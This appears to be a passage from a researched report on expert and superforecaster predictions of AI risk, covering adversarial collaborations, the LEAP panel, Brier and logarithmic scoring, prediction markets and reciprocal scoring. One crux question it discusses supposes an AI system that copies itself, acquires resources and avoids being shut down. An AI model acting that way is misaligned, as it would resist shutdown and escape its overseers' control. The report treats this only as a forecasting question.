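Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate is the stronger evidence, because someone who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable would also make extreme forecasts only for the long range.

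### A longer argument among fewer people

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the engagement explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports the study, and the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) summarises the findings.

The organisers chose 22 people for their opposing views. The 11 sceptics had given very low estimates in the XPT, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Choosing them this way partly answered the complaint that the XPT's experts had not been the best people to argue for concern. The size of the gap between the two groups reflects how the organisers picked them, so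 it is weak evidence of opinion in general.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their minds.

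The institute considers this moderate evidence against the engagement explanation, partly because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader of the summary disagreed on a detail, pointing out that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out that group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. Still, the groups had far more discussion than in the XPT and reached little more agreement.

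Participants also looked for cruxes, short-range questions whose answers would change their long-range estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

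A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. For their beliefs to be consistent, today's estimate must equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities. If x is their estimate after a negative finding, then 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%, so x is about 0.09%. They were thus 99% confident that their estimate would barely change. A negative finding would be more informative for the concerned group, because years would have passed without a danger they had thought plausible.

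For the median pair of participants, the institute expected this kind of crux to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5%. Other cruxes differed between the groups: the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, and a war between major powers would also have changed their estimates. The sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which get much of the attention in public debate, were weak cruxes for both groups. A strong crux for both was whether their own peers would change their minds, which fits the idea that people trust their own side most.

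The 5% figure covers one question at a time. Several surprises in the same direction might move people much further, but the organisers couldn't ask about every combination of answers, because thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion. Nobody knows how well people predict their own changes of mind, either.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the concerned group 40%. Part of this agreement arose because the question was broader, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. But the groups differed greatly on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics'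 was 2450. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

Other adversarial collaborations have changed more minds, at least by the participants' own accounts. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run studies together and could point to new data, while the AI participants relied mostly on arguments.

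### Asking the same people again

Karger's lessons from the XPT were to ask fewer questions, give the debates more structure and recruit experts from a defined population. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute dropped the four-month online discussion and surveyed experts instead, with the option of surveying them again.

LEAP, the institute's standing panel, uses repeated questioning on a larger scale. The institute recruited 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public to answer questions roughly every month for three years. The experts include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers.

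In the first wave of LEAP, in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists gave a probability for each level, and the institute calculated an average from these. It asked again in April and May 2026 and compared the answers of people who had completed both waves, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

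| Group | 2025 mean | 2026 mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Drop-out between the waves can't have produced the change, because the same people answered both times. Persuasion by other panellists is also unlikely, since LEAP has no stage in which they argue with each other. If the two groups had simply moved towards each other, the experts' average would have fallen, but both averages rose. The most likely cause is nine months of news about AI, which everyone could see. Some panellists may have read the published results of the first wave, so they could still have influenced each other. The institute could test for this by showing the group's reasons to a random half of the panel and comparing how far each half moved.

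The averages don't show how much individual answers changed. About 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. A full level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so some of these changes probably reflect inconsistent use of the scale. The averages also treat every step on the scale as equal, although the step from electricity to agriculture may be much larger than the one before it.

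LEAP's superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts on every measure. In the 2026 wave, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. Even 2028 may be too late, because models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That doesn't establish an 80% success rate on METR's test, however.

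LEAP defined AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The widely quoted median date of 2050 applies only if that happens. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

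## Scoring forecasts, and deciding whose to trust

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's shorter-range questions had resolved, so the organisers could compare the two groups' forecasts with what happened. Participants had made these forecasts in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to the actual results on four AI benchmarks:

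| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability.

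### How the choice of score changes the gap

If the Olympiad figures, 2.3% and 8.6%, were single forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score would be (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955 and the experts' would be (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835, because the event happened. Another common measure, the logarithmic score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The superforecasters would score 3.77 and the experts 2.45. Lower is better on both measures, so the superforecasters would do 14% worse on the first and 54% worse on the second.

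The difference arises because a Brier score can't exceed 1. Two people who thought an event very unlikely will both score close to 1 if it happens, even if one gave it four times the probability the other did. The logarithmic score has no upper limit. Halving the probability of something that then happens always adds 0.69, whether the forecast drops from 50% to 25% or from 2% to 1%.

The choice between Brier and logarithmic scoring matters most for disasters. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.9998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. If it doesn't happen, both forecasters score almost zero under either rule, so years without a catastrophe give very little evidence about which of them was right.

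### The result across all 38 questions

The experts' lead on AI disappears in the full set of questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

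Climate technology helps explain why the experts had no overall lead. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and they were right only about AI. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about the technology they study, though two fields are too few to establish that.

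The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a larger gain than choosing one group over the other would have given. But the median did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters did no better than one that assumed nothing would change. The institute points out that many questions suited these algorithms because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. An organiser should still calculate such a baseline before paying for a panel, since the calculation costs almost nothing.

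### Whose estimates of AI risk deserve weight

The case for superforecasters rests mainly on work by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites evidence that they stayed accurate on geopolitical questions over several years, so luck can't explain their results. Tetlock and Mellers's project reported that its best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of four rival teams (*Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*). They also beat a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by about 34%. Self-selection is less of a problem with superforecasters than with the XPT's experts.

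Some of superforecasters' advantage may come from effort. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 17 superforecasters were more accurate than ordinary participants who had the same incentive to be accurate. But the median superforecaster spent 135 minutes on the ten questions, compared with 41 minutes for the median ordinary participant. Effort is a good reason to trust someone's forecast for next month, but it helps less with forecasts for 2100, because there may be nothing useful to look up.

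Gruetzemacher doubts that superforecasters have any skill beyond five years and relies on technical experts instead. Tetlock also doesn't claim much for long-range forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expect the most useful participants to be people who update well over short ranges, and argue that even one to five years of foresight would be valuable. The disagreement is about how much a good short-range record should count on a question about 2100.

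The results on the four AI benchmarks favour the experts, but they aren't independent. The rapid improvement of language models drove all four, so anyone who failed to foresee it would have done badly on every one. The benchmarks also measure only what AI can do. Most of the disagreement about extinction remained when the XPT's participants assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, so being right about the speed of progress settles only a small part of that disagreement.

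Newer evidence also suggests that skill at forecasting benchmarks doesn't carry over to forecasting AI's effects. Respondents to the online survey about AI in 2025 were about right on benchmarks, but Epoch AI reports that they expected $16 billion in annualised revenue for three leading AI companies, about half the actual $30.4 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help make biological, chemical or similar weapons, which respondents had given only a 30% chance of happening.

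The most direct test is to compare the accuracy of the XPT's participants with their estimates of long-run risk. The institute found correlations close to zero for AI and the other risks, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because each person answered only some of the questions and luck affects a score based on so few. Still, neither the superforecasters nor the experts can claim that the more accurate forecasters agree with them. A planner has some reason to expect faster AI progress than superforecasters did in 2022, but the 38 questions give almost no help in choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the experts' 3%.

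### Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

A prediction market gives people a financial reason to correct a forecast they think is wrong. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 40 cents and Carla thinks the event has a 55% chance, she buys because she expects to make 15 cents on each one. Purchases like hers push the price up, and sales by people who think it's too high push it down. Observers read a price of 47 cents as a 47% probability.

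On Metaculus, people submit probabilities instead of trading. The site publishes the median of their forecasts as its "community prediction". It has also published a second figure, calculated by giving more weight to people with better records and then moving the result away from 50%, because pooled forecasts tend to be too cautious.

Three staff members at Metaculus scored the site's resolved AI questions in an early analysis. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's Brier score was 0.207 and the weighted forecast's was 0.182, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. On 88 questions about quantities or dates, the community scored 0.096 on a similar measure, compared with 0.172 for treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Critics had called the yes-or-no results close to chance. The staff replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have scored worse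 than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the questions were hard to predict.

The reply is sound, but Metaculus did worse on AI than on other subjects. Its score across all topics was about 0.126 around that time, according to a reader's comment on *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*. The site's estimates for AGI have also moved from about 50 years away to about five, according to Sarma and colleagues. If the newer estimate is right, the older one was decades too late.

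Prices on active markets are hard to beat on short-range questions. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with human forecasters. On some questions, forecasters see the current market price before they answer. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed the results for 527 forecasters, most of them AI systems, and found that none was significantly more accurate than the price after correcting for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that the best AI systems were about as accurate as that median. Convening a panel may therefore add little when a short-range question already has a busy market. However, these questions cover many subjects, and the results don't show how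 well markets forecast AI.

Few prediction markets attract much trading on the questions that matter to planners. Accuracy improves with the number of bettors, as Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) notes, but about 90% of the trading on Kalshi, one of the largest markets, is on sport. Prices can also swing widely when a danger is unfamiliar. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) describes a market on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. The price reached 19% after an outbreak on a cruise ship, then fell to 5%.

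Distant outcomes are harder still, because traders have to tie up their money. Suppose a contract is certain to pay $1 in 2100, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. The contract is worth $1/1.04⁷⁴ to her today, or about 5 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would think an event that was sure to happen had a 5% chance. Paying interest on deposits would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help with extinction. Even a trader convinced that extinction was coming would have no financial reason to bet on it, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. A lesser catastrophe might still destroy the market or make its currency worthless.

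*Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a proposal to shorten the long wait for payment with a chain of markets. Traders today would bet on the price in a similar market five years from now, traders in that market would bet on the price in the next one, and so on until the outcome. Until the last market, though, traders would be betting on future opinion, and a mistaken belief could be profitable for as long as later traders shared it.

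### Paying people to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions, also scores forecasters against other people's opinions. The organiser splits forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close they come to the other team's median. Suppose the question is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the other team's median is 3%. A forecast of 4% has a squared error of (0.04 − 0.03)² = 0.0001, and one of 10% has a squared error of 0.0049. Both forecasters can learn their scores the same day.

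Karger and colleagues use an example to explain why this might produce careful answers. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could guess zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could all guess zero, but if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too. The argument assumes that serious work leads everyone to the same answer, but the XPT's participants worked for months without reaching agreement.

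To test reciprocal scoring, the researchers asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices at the end of the month. They told one randomly chosen group that prizes would depend on accuracy, another that prizes would depend on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that nobody would score their answers. The first two groups were almost equally accurate on the main measure, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring can therefore motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring. But the questions resolved within four weeks, and the panelists were already known to be good at that kind of question.

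A second study used questions that nobody could settle directly. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 possible COVID-19 policies would save. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Good judgment could explain this agreement, but *Mantic Monday* points out that forecasters can also agree because they have all found the same well-known paper.

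The main objection to the method is that it rewards errors the two groups share. If everyone expects the other group to be too optimistic about pandemics, the best strategy is to be too optimistic as well. Karger and colleagues reply that organisers should use only people with strong records, who have no reason to expect bias from one another. That works where a record on similar questions exists, but nobody has one for human extinction. Even on COVID-19, skilled forecasters shared a large error. Their median forecast was 110,000 American deaths in 2021, but the actual number had reached about 317,000 by the end of September.

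People may also leave out what they alone know, since the other team won't have taken it into account. The proposed solution is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But large teams don't help with facts known only to one AI company's staff, and such knowledge is one of the main reasons to ask experts. In the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 people who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

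Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that predicting opinion is a second-best measure. They would trust it only where it proves useful, for example by making estimates less erratic or predicting outcomes that researchers can check. They suggest pairing every long-range question with one about the other team's forecast, so that participants get quick feedback and researchers can eventually compare the two.

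### When readers confuse a prediction with a belief

A question in LEAP's first wave shows how easily people can confuse a forecast of what experts will say with a forecast of what will happen. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

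Two people can give the same answer to that question and hold very different beliefs. Suppose Dev thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. His average expectation is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20% = 24%. Elena thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 0% if it doesn't. Her average expectation is also 0.3 × 80% = 24%.

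Yarrow Bouchard raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), and the blogger titotal worked through the mathematics. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger defended the question itself because the institute can score the answers in 2030 and values experts' predictions of what their peers will conclude. Those aims are reasonable, but the correction can't establish what respondents meant. At least one superforecaster said he had given his own probability of rapid progress, and others may have done the same. Titotal proposes asking for both a personal probability and a prediction about the panel, and scoring only the prediction about the panel.

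### Near-term signs of long-run outcomes

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose asking about near-term events that bear on the distant outcome. For a scenario in which AI disrupts white-collar work by 2040, they would choose several early signs that are each strongly correlated with the outcome but only weakly correlated with one another.

Suppose a planner gives the disruption a 20% chance, and each of three signs is twice as likely to appear if the disruption is coming. The odds start at 1 to 4. If all three signs appear and they are otherwise independent, the odds double three times to 8 to 4, a probability of 67%. If the three signs always appear together, they count as one, and the probability rises only to 33%. The XPT's four AI benchmarks are close to the second case. The calculation also assumes that each sign is twice as likely before a disruption. That figure is an expert's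 guess, and nobody can check it until much later.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts over eight years. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' logarithmic score will be 4.61 and the experts' 2.41, a clear win for the experts because lower scores are better. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.09, and the superforecasters will win by very little.
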